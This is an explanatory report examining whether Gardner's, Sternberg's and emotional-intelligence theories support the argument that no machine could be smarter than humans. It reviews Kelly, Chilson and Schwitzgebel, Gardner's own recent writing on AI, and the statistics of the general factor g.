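# Multiple-intelligences theories as an argument against machine superintelligence

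## The theories and the terms of the dispute

The multiple-intelligences argument against machine superintelligence starts from the view, held by some psychologists, that human intelligence consists of several largely separate abilities, such as skill with words, music or other people, with no general ability behind them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, or at least that no machine will fit that description. A computer may do arithmetic faster than any person but be useless at calming a frightened child, and there is no obvious way to combine the two abilities into a single measure of intelligence.

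In this report, *pluralist theory* means the psychological view, and *pluralist objection* means the conclusion about machines. Some people who make the objection mean that no machine could be ranked above humans in intelligence, because the meaning of the word rules out such a ranking. Others make only the weaker forecast that no machine will in fact rank above humans. A theory of the human mind might support one of these claims without supporting the other.

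Arguments from multiple intelligences usually target superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, and a chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't meet it, because chess is only one domain. So pointing out that intelligence has many sides doesn't by itself contradict Bostrom. A critic must also argue that nothing could be far ahead on nearly all of those sides, or that being so far ahead wouldn't amount to being more intelligent.

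Defenders of the objection draw on Howard Gardner, Robert Sternberg and research into emotional intelligence to support its premise about people. These theories are quite different, and some support the objection more than others.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

Gardner, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, spent years studying both brain-damaged patients and children learning to sing, draw and tell stories. In *Frames of Mind*, Gardner (1983) drew on this work to propose seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (control of one's body, as dancers and surgeons need), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). In the mid-1990s Gardner added an eighth, naturalist intelligence, the capacity to tell apart natural things such as plants, animals and clouds. Gardner has also considered an existential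 intelligence, for big questions about life and death, but has not added it to the list.

Gardner defines an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or make products that at least one culture values. It is a potential and not a finished skill. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a handbook chapter that Gardner wrote with Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), illustrates the difference with a musical performance, which takes bodily, spatial and probably personal intelligence as well as musical intelligence. The chapter gives the theory's two main claims as that every human being has all the intelligences and that no two people have the same profile of strengths and weaknesses. It also corrects the popular misreading that Gardner promised everybody is gifted at something. Here, an *ability profile* is the list of one person's levels across the abilities.

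Hardly any psychologist would dispute those two claims. The contentious claim is that the intelligences are separate. Gardner compares the mind to a set of discrete computers that work somewhat independently, and he holds that how well a person handles one kind of content predicts little about how well they handle another.

To decide what belongs on the list, Gardner checks each candidate against eight "signs":

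1. Brain damage can destroy the ability and leave others intact, or the reverse. Gardner thinks this may be the most instructive evidence of all.
2. There are prodigies, savants or other exceptional people in whom the ability stands far above, or far below, everything else they can do.
3. The ability has a core operation, some basic way of processing a particular kind of input. Sensitivity to relations of pitch is one for music.
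4. It develops along a course of its own, from the beginnings every novice passes through to expert performance.
5. It has a plausible evolutionary history, ideally with forerunners in other species, such as birdsong or the social life of primates.
6. Laboratory experiments support it, for example by showing which tasks interfere with each other when a person does both, and whether practice on one carries over to another.
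7. Scores on tests support it. Tests of the same intelligence should correlate highly with one another, and less highly with tests of the other intelligences.
8. People can encode it in a symbol system, as they do with writing, pictures and mathematics.

Gardner's case for music shows how he applies the list. According to Education Week (1987), he drew on composers' accounts of writing music, the growth of musical competence in children, the evolution and neurology of music in birds and humans, injuries that severely impair language but leave musical ability relatively intact, and autistic children with unusual musical talent. More recently, Gardner (2026) turned to the boundary between language and logic in *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence*. The paper cites work by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues with two patients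 who could not produce or understand ordinary speech because of severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. The researchers gave them puzzles without words, such as completing a matrix of geometric patterns or finding the rule that turns one string of digits into another. People with aphasia this severe can still succeed at logical reasoning.

Gardner sets no fixed threshold for the signs. A candidate can be accepted despite missing one or rejected despite showing one or two, and he concedes that the selection resembles an artistic judgment more than a scientific assessment. Before the signs are considered, a candidate must also meet a requirement of usefulness. The ability to recognise faces seems relatively autonomous, has its own area in the brain and follows its own course of development, but Gardner excludes it because cultures don't seem to prize it highly. He excludes a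 keen sense of smell for the same reason. The number eight therefore depends partly on what societies value and should not be read as a count of the brain's separate systems. Gardner himself calls the intelligences "useful fictions" and denies that there could ever be a final list.

The word "intelligences" also mattered. In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, an interview for a Chinese journal, Gardner (2026) remarked that if the theory had been about "multiple talents", even critics would have agreed and let the topic drop. The pluralist objection likewise sounds much less like a proof when it is reworded as "Humans have several talents, so no machine could surpass them".

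### Sternberg's three ways of using one mind

Sternberg, an American psychologist, published the triarchic theory of intelligence in 1985 and later developed it into the theory of successful intelligence. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2005) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, within one's society. People achieve those goals by using their strengths and working around their weaknesses, and by adapting to their surroundings, changing them or leaving for better ones. They need a mixture of analytical, creative and practical abilities to do this.

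All three rely on a single set of mental processes, which Sternberg calls components. People use some components to plan their thinking, monitor it and evaluate the result. They use others to carry out the plan, for instance by inferring how the first two words of an analogy are related, and a third group to learn. For example, a reader who sees the sentence "The blen rises in the east and sets in the west" can use one of these learning components to work out what a blen is, by comparing the new word with what they already know about the sun.

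What makes thinking analytical, creative or practical is the kind of problem to which a person applies these components. Analytical thinking deals with fairly familiar but abstract problems, like those in school, and creative thinking with relatively novel ones. Practical thinking handles the concrete difficulties of everyday life. Sternberg (2018), in *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It*, calls it the key point that the same components are at work throughout and only their application differs. That article also describes wisdom, the use of all three kinds of thinking for a common good, as a fourth kind. (The "tri" in "triarchic", incidentally, comes from the theory's three parts, which deal with the components, with novelty and practice, and with a person's surroundings.)

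Gardner divides the mind by content, while Sternberg divides it by how people use it. Gardner regards the two theories as complementary. In his example, a person can use linguistic intelligence analytically to analyse a poem, creatively to write one, or practically to choose a greeting card.

Gardner describes the intelligences as separate computers, whereas Sternberg describes three abilities that use the same mental components. This difference is a problem for the pluralist objection. Sternberg insists that virtually nobody is good at everything or bad at everything, but shared components give little support to the claim that nothing general underlies the three abilities. His definition of intelligence helps the objection more. If intelligence means success at one's own goals, then, as Sternberg says outright, it means something a little different for a would-be judge and a would-be novelist.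 That makes it difficult to compare even two people, let alone a person and a machine.

### Emotional intelligence

Salovey and Mayer (1990), in *Emotional Intelligence*, first formally defined emotional intelligence as the ability to monitor and distinguish one's own and other people's feelings and to use that information to guide thought and action. They placed it within Gardner's interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligences, and argued that it could count as an intelligence whether or not it correlates with the others. Five years later Daniel Goleman, a science journalist at the *New York Times*, popularized and greatly broadened the idea in a bestseller. As Mayer and Cobb (2000) recount in *Educational Policy on Emotional Intelligence*, Goleman added optimism, persistence and motivation, equated emotional intelligence with character, and claimed that it predicts success in life as well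 as IQ does, and sometimes better. The term has since covered both this broad version and a narrower one, *ability emotional intelligence*, which is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Psychologists measure this skill by setting problems with scored answers, not by asking people to rate their own. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*, now classify it as one of several broad abilities under a general one, whereas the pluralist objection needs it to be independent of any general ability.

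### Standard deviation, correlation and IQ

The case for a general ability rests on test scores, and following it takes three pieces of arithmetic. Suppose four people take a vocabulary test and a test of rotating shapes in the mind, with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13 | 43 |
| Ben | 19 | 57 |
| Chloe | 21 | 49 |
| Dev | 27 | 51 |

The *standard deviation* measures how widely scores spread around their average. The four vocabulary scores average 20 and differ from that average by 7, 1, 1 and 7 points. The squares of those differences (49, 1, 1 and 49) average 25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 25, which is 5. The rotation scores average 50 and also have a standard deviation of 5.

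A *correlation* measures how far two sets of scores go together across a group. It runs from −1 through 0, where there is no overall tendency for one to rise or fall in a straight line with the other, to +1, where one set predicts the other perfectly. To compute it, first restate each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Ana is at −1.4 on both tests, Ben at −0.2 and +1.4, Chloe at +0.2 and −0.2, Dev at +1.4 and +0.2. Multiply each person's pair of numbers and average the four products:

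(1.96 − 0.28 − 0.04 + 0.28) ÷ 4 = 0.48

Mayer and colleagues report that general intelligence correlates at about 0.30 with the personality trait of openness and near zero with extraversion.

Ben is below average at vocabulary and the best of the four at rotation, but the correlation is still solidly positive. A correlation describes a group, and people within that group can still have lopsided profiles. The existence of a brilliant mathematician with no social sense therefore doesn't show that there is no general ability.

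*IQ* restates a test result on a scale where the average for people of the same age is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. If Dev's age group averages 20 on the vocabulary test with a standard deviation of 5, Dev's 27 is 1.4 standard deviations above average, which gives an IQ score of 100 + (1.4 × 15) = 121. Real IQ tests combine several subtest results into one *composite score* by weighting and adding them. An IQ score is a person's standing relative to others of the same age, not an amount of anything, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

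### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman argued that a general ability runs through all intellectual activity. This view is based on what is now called the *positive manifold*, the observation that people's scores on different mental tests nearly all correlate positively, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists use factor analysis, a method for condensing many correlations into a few dimensions, to extract the *general factor*, or *g*, from such scores. This single dimension summarises what the scores have in common across a population.

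Most researchers who accept g also recognize many distinct abilities. In the *hierarchical model* that Mayer and colleagues describe, g is at the top, narrow skills are at the bottom, and between them are eight to fifteen *broad abilities*, such as verbal knowledge, spatial processing and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Researchers who accept g disagree with multiple-intelligences theorists over whether people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others.

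Davis and colleagues, who side with Gardner, acknowledge that g remains the predominant conception of intelligence in academic psychology, and that correlations among tests provide considerable evidence for it. But they object that nobody has satisfactorily said what g is. It might be speed, skill at following instructions, or motivation to do well at an artificial task. They add that the usual tests, which consist of oral questions or paper-and-pencil exercises, may miss much of what people can do. Sternberg also objects to narrow testing, but observes that the field, after perhaps a brief interest in broader theories, seems to be moving back towards g.

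Much of the evidence Gardner finds impressive cannot settle this disagreement. An injury that removes language but spares logic shows that the two depend on different mechanisms in the brain, but it doesn't show whether people who are good at one are usually good at the other. Similarly, a car's brakes can fail while its engine runs perfectly, yet expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better engines.

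Even Gardner's seventh sign, which concerns test scores, does not clearly favor his theory. Davis and colleagues propose testing the theory by checking whether skills within one intelligence correlate more highly with each other than with skills belonging to another. But the hierarchical model implies the same pattern, since two verbal tests share a broad ability as well as g, while a verbal test and a spatial test may share only g. The two views differ on how large the correlations between intelligences should be. If Gardner is right that facility with one kind of content predicts little about facility with another, these correlations should be close to zero.

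## How the theories are used to deny that machines could be smarter than humans

Few writers who apply the pluralist theory to AI discuss correlations between tests. Most start from a view of what minds are like, and the best-known version of that view comes from a technology writer, not a psychologist.

### Kevin Kelly's space of possible minds

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine on his blog The Technium, lists five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and answers each with a "heresy" that he thinks has better evidence. The first heresy is that intelligence has many dimensions, which in Kelly's view leaves the phrase "smarter than humans" without a meaning. Another is that humans don't have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either. The other three concern the cost of copying human thought in silicon, the limits of each kind of intelligence,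 and the slow experiments that even a brilliant mind would need to cure cancer. Someone could accept these three and still think a machine might be smarter than any human.

Kelly objects to a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that shows intelligence rising along one line from small animals to human geniuses and beyond, as if it were loudness in decibels. He would replace the line with a space that has one dimension for each kind of thinking. Minds combine these kinds in different strengths, and human minds occupy one corner of the space. Machines already outdo people at some kinds, such as arithmetic and recall. Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that no animal has, much as they built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. He thinks a machine that uses them to solve a problem we couldn't will only be different from us, even though we will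 want to call it smarter.

This view still allows some comparisons between people and machines. Kelly says that a calculator beats us at arithmetic, which requires a scale for arithmetic that covers both. But he rejects adding such comparisons up.

Kelly credits the idea of a plural mind to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who described the mind as a society of many simple processes. Two years earlier, in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), Kelly had also called human intelligence "a society of intelligences". But Minsky's idea is about how a single mind works. It implies nothing about whether people who are good with words tend to be good with shapes, which is where Gardner disagrees with psychologists who accept g. A person whose mind is a society of simple processes could still be good at everything.

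Kelly's essay mentions neither Gardner nor Sternberg. His own list of human kinds of thinking includes deduction, induction, spatial logic, emotional intelligence and two sorts of memory. A psychologist who accepts g could agree with nearly all of it, since the hierarchical model has a layer of broad abilities much like these. Kelly's readers made the link to Gardner. John Naughton recommended the essay in *Links for today* (2017), on the blog Memex, because it attacks the assumption that intelligence has one dimension, and added, "Nobody who has read Howard Gardner can agree with that proposition." The computer scientist Edward Felten titled his critical reply on Princeton's CITP Blog *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Naughton's remark is too strong, because academic psychologists have had Gardner's book since 1983 and g is still their predominant conception of intelligence.

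Kelly's essay also forecasts that machines will overtake people at many kinds of thinking, but that no single machine will be better than us at everything we do. He compares AI to the machines of the industrial revolution. After two centuries, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This is weak evidence about AI, because engineers designed most of those machines for one job and had little reason to build one that could do everything. The forecast also depends on what counts as one entity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human level to superintelligence, allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

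Kelly ends by saying that he could be wrong, that somebody might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the probability of a superhuman AI is small but greater than zero. If the idea of a superhuman AI were meaningless, it couldn't have a probability, so by this point he is defending only the forecast that one is unlikely.

Kelly still believes there are many kinds of thinking, but he now rates machines more highly. For *The Periodic Table of Cognition* he had ChatGPT help him list the elements of thought. It suggested 49, which the table colours by how well engineers can reproduce each one. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (February 2026), he sorts thinking into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. He writes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already "greatly" exceed humans at the first, but have a patchy grasp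 of the physical world and don't learn continuously. He treats both gaps as unsolved engineering problems. He isn't sure that present designs can close them, but neither essay argues that they are permanent.

### Gould, Gardner and the "linear model"

A writer for The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, praised Kelly's essay and connected it to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man*. Gould accused g's defenders of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a thing. He said they had treated a number as if it were something in the head, and then ranked people's worth by it. The writer sees the same mistake in AI, and argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent, since each is good at different things. If Kelly is right, the writer adds, a commitment to g will hold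 AI researchers back until they abandon it.

The post offers no evidence that AI researchers have any such commitment. An engineer can try to build a system that handles many tasks without having a view on why people's test scores correlate. Much of the writer's worry is moral. The writer fears that if people judge machines superior in g and treat g as the measure of worth, they will regard ordinary humans as worth less. That worry assumes that machines could surpass humans in g.

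In a postscript, the writer concedes that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, and that IQ tests have predictive power, but doesn't think this undermines the argument. The concession is compatible with Gould's charge, because a correlation doesn't prove that a single thing in the head produces it. But the writer has conceded the positive manifold, and it's hard to see how abilities that go together could be as separate as Gardner says.

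Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, give the most careful recent version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They cite Gardner and reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, in which all intelligent beings have a rough place on one scale, with specialised AI below humans, artificial general intelligence (AGI) about level with them and superintelligence above.

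Chilson and Schwitzgebel first object to treating human intelligence as a point on a scale. They argue that people move the point whenever a machine reaches it, as they did with chess, and that nobody has a principled way to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. The scale also takes whatever humans happen to be good at as its standard, so apes score lower because they can't spell. Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that a real general ability, one that scientists could measure and that underlay performance in many domains, would partly solve these problems. They cite Gardner to cast doubt on such an ability. From *Frames of Mind* they take the view that evolution has prepared people for particular intellectual operations, which replaces an older picture of the mind as an all-purpose information processor. They give the example of vision, where picking out objects in a cluttered room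 takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to class it with solving verbal puzzles. They argue that any construct that covers both is a human invention.

They also make an argument that doesn't depend on Gardner's theory. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and more general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a wider range of them. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of weighting them into a single score would be arbitrary.

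They do rely on Gardner for a claim about data. They say that the uneven skills of animals parallel his observations about the "poor correlations" among people's intellectual skills, and they treat those poor correlations as a fact that justifies caution about single scales. They report no test results showing that the correlations are poor, and the positive manifold is evidence that they aren't. They mention savants as a challenge to the "naive assumption" that high ability in one area tends to go with high ability in another, but abilities can be strongly correlated even if a few people's are very uneven.

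By their own account, a linear scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If the correlations are strong, a single number loses much less. The argument about arbitrary weights would still hold, but it would be weaker, because different reasonable weightings would tend to rank people similarly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns we aren't used to. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such machines savant systems, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think these are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually everything. As long as AI has a different architecture from ours, they write, humans will probably keep some strengths. But a different architecture is a better reason to expect a different mix of abilities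 than to expect that some of them will fall below ours. A pocket calculator works nothing like an abacus, yet it is better at every kind of sum.

They also use the same pluralism to argue against people who dismiss AI. A single error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't show that a program lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it.

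### Gardner in the debate over AGI

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) of Salford Business School go through Gardner's eight intelligences and ask what each would involve in a machine. Intrapersonal intelligence, for instance, becomes a model's ability to judge its own uncertainty and to resist telling users what they want to hear. They point out that companies define AGI by comparison with humans without saying whether they mean the best human at each task, a random one or the average. They quote Gardner's remark that people have "very jagged cognitive profiles" and propose replacing the single threshold of AGI with "Artificial Multiple Intelligences".

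This proposal changes what is being measured as well as the number of scales. Fletcher and Khan attribute the new quality to a whole arrangement of models, tools, human overseers and organisations, and they require it to be economically sustainable and publicly legitimate. These are reasonable requirements for a technology, but they aren't abilities in Gardner's sense, and a machine could fall short on them while outperforming everybody at all eight intelligences. Fletcher and Khan don't deny this possibility. At one point they use Gardner in the machines' favour. They reason that the humans who lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, can still be intelligent overall, because strength in one intelligence doesn't imply strength in another. By the same reasoning, a computer that can't comfort a frightened child might still be highly intelligent.

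Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, researchers at the University of Copenhagen, contrast two views of intelligence in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025). Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal process that scientists can discover, so systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, each of which can be understood only in its own context, which makes comparing the intelligence of different systems impossible or meaningless. Realists therefore worry most about superintelligence, while pluralists worry most about harms in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal justice. Oldenburg and colleagues name Gardner as one source of the pluralist view.

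They also point out that if every strategy that lets a creature cope with its surroundings counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and it becomes more useful to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous one system is to another. A pluralist who holds this view can refuse to call a machine smarter than humans, but must still decide whether it could outmanoeuvre them.

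Gardner's own pluralism is milder. In *Multiple Intelligences and Multiple Successes*, Gardner (2024) repeats that it is a mistake to rank everybody on a single intelligence, but holds that a person's musical, spatial or interpersonal intelligence should in principle be measurable with reliable instruments. He therefore accepts a ranking on each intelligence, and his position doesn't make it meaningless to say that a machine ranks above every human on one or all of them.

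Sternberg is nearly absent from the debate. None of the arguments above uses his triarchic theory, though *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists his *Beyond IQ* and Gardner's *Frames of Mind* in its references.

### Specialisation without the psychology of intelligence

Other critics of AGI make arguments similar to Gardner's without drawing on him. In *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), the blogger 4gravitons quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares "general intelligence" to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Metzl writes in *Smarter machines are going to need wiser humans* that "AGI is BS", partly because the term suggests that intelligence exists on a single ladder.

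The AI researcher Yann LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". They say that evolution made us good at what survival required, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They describe Magnus Carlsen as a great chess player only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, they replied that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

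Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialised machines on evolutionary biology and computer science. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem, and add that a system training on several tasks at once can get worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. They conclude that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs. They also cite some psychology, on biases in human judgment and on minds that evolved for an environment that no longer exists. But they don't rely on Gardner, Sternberg or the dispute over g, and their argument doesn't depend on whether people's abilities correlate.

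The four researchers reject general intelligence as firmly as Kelly does, but they still think AI could overtake humans. The goal they set for the field, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is AI that can adapt to exceed humans "at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

### Three conclusions that writers run together

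Part of the confusion is that "intelligence isn't one thing" can lead to at least three conclusions about machines.

**No single scale exists.** This is a claim about measurement, and people who accept it can go on comparing systems. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) suggest that intelligence may be only a family of loosely related abilities, and would have researchers measure generality instead. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

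$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does at task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of meeting each task. If $Q$ gives equal weight to translation, programming and planning a journey, a model that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 has a generality of 0.7. Somebody has to choose $Q$, so there is still the problem of how to weight the tasks. Dhar and colleagues also warn that two models with the same average can differ greatly, because one may fail at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. But they can still ask whether one system performs better than another across many tasks without assuming that intelligence is a single thing.

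*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, dismisses this objection as a quibble, like denying that machines can be larger than humans because "largeness" is ill-defined. The comparison works for a cargo ship, which is larger than a person by any measure, but not for a fishing rod, which is longer but lighter. Whether advanced AI will surpass people on every measure, like the ship, or only on some, like the rod, depends on what the machines can do, and a definition of intelligence can't settle it.

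The claim that no machine will exceed humans overall is a forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no scale exists. If "overall" has no meaning, then no machine will exceed humans overall, but humans don't exceed a pocket calculator overall either. The forecast has content only if "exceed humans overall" means something like "be ahead of humans in nearly everything", which is close to how Bostrom and *From AGI to ASI* define superintelligence.

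**Humans will keep certain intelligences for themselves.** Mia Keinanen, a former professional dancer who studied under Gardner, comes close to this view in *AI and Kinesthetic Intelligence* (2025), an essay on Gardner's website. Keinanen suggests that the other intelligences may be unable to exist without the bodily-kinesthetic one, which AI lacks because it has no body. This is an odd use of a theory that treats the intelligences as separate. Keinanen also accepts that humanoid robots may one day outshine us with flawless movement, and predicts a boom in live dance and sport because audiences will want to see human bodies perform. Audiences probably will want that, but their interest wouldn't make humans better at moving than robots, just as people still watch sprinters although cars are faster. Gardner himself thinks AI could make "most cognitive aspects of mind" optional for humans, according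 to Harvard Gazette's *How AI could radically change schools by 2050* (2025).

Anyone who says that humans will stay ahead of machines in an ability is comparing the two on that ability, and so must accept at least one scale for each such ability. A few remaining human strengths also wouldn't rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because his definition requires greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in "virtually all" domains, which allows exceptions.

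### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets out the pluralist objection in full. Put together from their various arguments, it runs as follows:

1. Human abilities are separate.
2. The same holds of minds in general, machines included.
3. Separate abilities have no common scale.
4. So no machine can be, or will be, smarter than humans.

The later sections test these steps in order, after a look at what Gardner and Sternberg have said about AI.

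The psychological theories bear mainly on step 1, because Gardner and Sternberg studied people. Step 2 needs separate support, which Kelly, along with Chilson and Schwitzgebel, looks for in the variety of animal minds and in how differently machines work. Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two. People often combine different things into one number, as decathlon scoring does with running, jumping and throwing, so the question is whether such a number means anything.

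Step 4 combines a claim about meaning with a forecast. If "smarter" means "higher on a single scale of intelligence", then the first three steps imply that no machine can be smarter than humans. They don't imply the forecast, because one machine could be far above the human level on every separate ability. The more separate the abilities are, the less reason there is to think that improving one must hold back another. To reach the forecast, a critic has to add a premise that doesn't come from Gardner, such as Kelly's claim that every design involves trade-offs.

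## What Gardner and Sternberg themselves say about AI

Gardner and Sternberg have both written about generative AI. Neither argues that the plurality of human intelligence prevents machines from surpassing people, and Gardner comes close to saying the opposite. He told the education policy analyst Rick Hess, in *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI* (August 2026), that when he first presented his theory it never occurred to him to think about computers. He only wanted to replace a single IQ score with several. His interest in AI began much later, when Anthea Roberts, a visiting law professor at Harvard, showed him how well it could synthesise information. His research team then used it to analyse long interviews with students, and it did in moments work that takes a person many hours.

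### The eight intelligences, one by one

In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura (2024) look for intelligence in animals, plants and computers. They call it "indefensible (if not perverse)" to withhold the word from computers, because that would be a judgment about definitions and not about what the machines do. They then check AI against Gardner's list:

| Intelligence | What Gardner and colleagues think AI can do |
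|---|---|
| Linguistic and logical-mathematical | Perform as well as people or better, even people thought to be savants |
| Musical | Recognise pieces, compose believable new ones in a given style, play standard works with nuance |
| Spatial | Master chess and Go; remember and cross difficult terrain, in the case of robots |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | Play instruments, handle objects of many shapes, compete in athletic events |
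| Naturalist | Sort plants, animals and manufactured goods into kinds |
| Interpersonal | Engage skilfully in diplomacy, selling and therapy, though perhaps not in the sense that a person does |
| Intrapersonal | Describe what it knows and how it would react, though this may not be self-understanding |

The essay gives examples from many different programs but no test results. Kelly could accept the whole table, because he forecasts only that no single machine will beat us at everything.

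Gardner and colleagues go further in their summary. They think that from the standpoint of a behaviourist, a psychologist who considers only behaviour, these systems are already more intelligent than humans. They also expect the systems to eventually exhibit "the full gamut of discernible human, animal, and plant intelligences", and possibly others that we can't imagine. They give no date, and exhibiting every intelligence isn't the same as exceeding people at each one. But if their forecast is right, no intelligence on Gardner's list will remain unique to humans.

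The remark about the behaviourist is also an overall comparison between machines and people, which the third step of the pluralist objection is supposed to rule out. Gardner and colleagues don't explain how they would combine eight intelligences to make this comparison. They are more careful about individuals, and wouldn't call one dog more intelligent than another because they can't control how the two animals live. They would, however, compare apes with baboons on a given criterion.

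### Why they hesitate over the personal intelligences

Gardner and colleagues doubt that a program's replies have the same status as those of a person reflecting on a life they have felt. They think it may be a "category error" to say that a program understands itself, because an actor can feign misery without being miserable.

They support this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines a person who knows only English, alone in a room with instructions for answering questions in Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the instructions to pass back suitable replies. The room seems to them to understand Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise converse without understanding anything. Gardner and colleagues note that many scholars disagree, including some who hold that responding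 appropriately is all there is to understanding.

Even if Searle is right, his argument is about whether a machine understands, not how well it performs, since he stipulates that its replies are good. He could deny that a machine understood a frightened child even if it calmed the child as well as a good nurse can. And Gardner's definition of an intelligence doesn't mention feeling.

Experience is harder to set aside for intrapersonal intelligence, because nobody can understand their own feelings without having some. But self-knowledge also includes knowing what one knows and predicting what one will do, and researchers can test a machine on both.

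In the essay, Gardner and colleagues propose six "symptoms" of intelligence that could apply to anything from a rose bush to a robot: solving problems, making useful products, communicating information, improving with practice, teaching others of one's kind, and being conscious. They don't treat experience as a requirement for intelligence in general. They warn against believing a machine that claims to be conscious, but they think many computer systems deserve to be called intelligent because these systems show a reasonable number of the symptoms.

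Gardner has since come to rate machines' interpersonal skill more highly. He writes in *Could B.F. Skinner—the archetypical behaviorist psychologist—have been right* (2026) that an AI therapist that reflects along with its patients and offers them alternatives would be more effective than most human therapists, though he would still rather see the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, his college tutor. This is his opinion, and he cites no trials of AI therapy.

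In the same essay, Gardner reconsiders his long opposition to Skinner, the best-known behaviourist. AI learns from huge numbers of examples, without the mental faculties that evolution gave people, and often classifies things more accurately than they do. Gardner and his colleagues had judged that, from a behaviourist point of view, machines are more intelligent than us, and he now accepts parts of that view. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose reply Gardner prints at the end, thinks Skinner deserves less credit. He says AI tutors are awe-inspiring because they understand so much, including what their pupils understand. If they do understand, Searle's argument doesn't apply to them.

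### Gardner on AGI

In most of his recent statements about AI, Gardner uses a different list, the five kinds of mind that he thinks education should develop. The list comes from his book *Five Minds for the Future*. The disciplined mind masters a subject, the synthesizing mind combines information from many sources, and the creating mind produces something new that lasts. The respectful mind is for dealing with other people, and the ethical mind is for the dilemmas of work and citizenship.

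Gardner (2025), in *Five Minds…Rethinking Education in the Era of AI General Intelligence*, writes that AI appears to be superior to humans at the first three of the five minds. He would "dare to suggest" that its knowledge, synthesis and creativity equal or surpass those of any group one might choose, including Nobel Prize winners. According to the Harvard Gazette, these were the three he meant when he called most cognitive aspects of mind optional for humans at the Harvard forum in September 2025. He considers them optional because machines will do them so well.

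In *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet* (February 2026), Gardner sees a "very real likelihood" of artificial general intelligence, which he describes as systems "smarter than human beings, and perhaps, even smarter than the entire human community". Many writers would call such a system a superintelligence. Gardner uses the phrase "smarter than human beings" without apparent difficulty, although other people use his theory to argue that it has no clear meaning. He doesn't say how the phrase fits with separate intelligences. He might mean that such systems would be ahead of humans on each of them, which his theory allows.

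By August 2026 he was telling Hess that well-designed AI will outperform even the most gifted instructor. He says people should keep cooking or studying ancient history because they enjoy it, whether or not AI does it better. He adds that people motivated enough to stretch their abilities may "perhaps" create things that AI cannot, maybe even poems or stories. He offers this only as a hope, but it is the closest he comes to reserving any cognitive work for humans.

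### What Gardner wants people to keep

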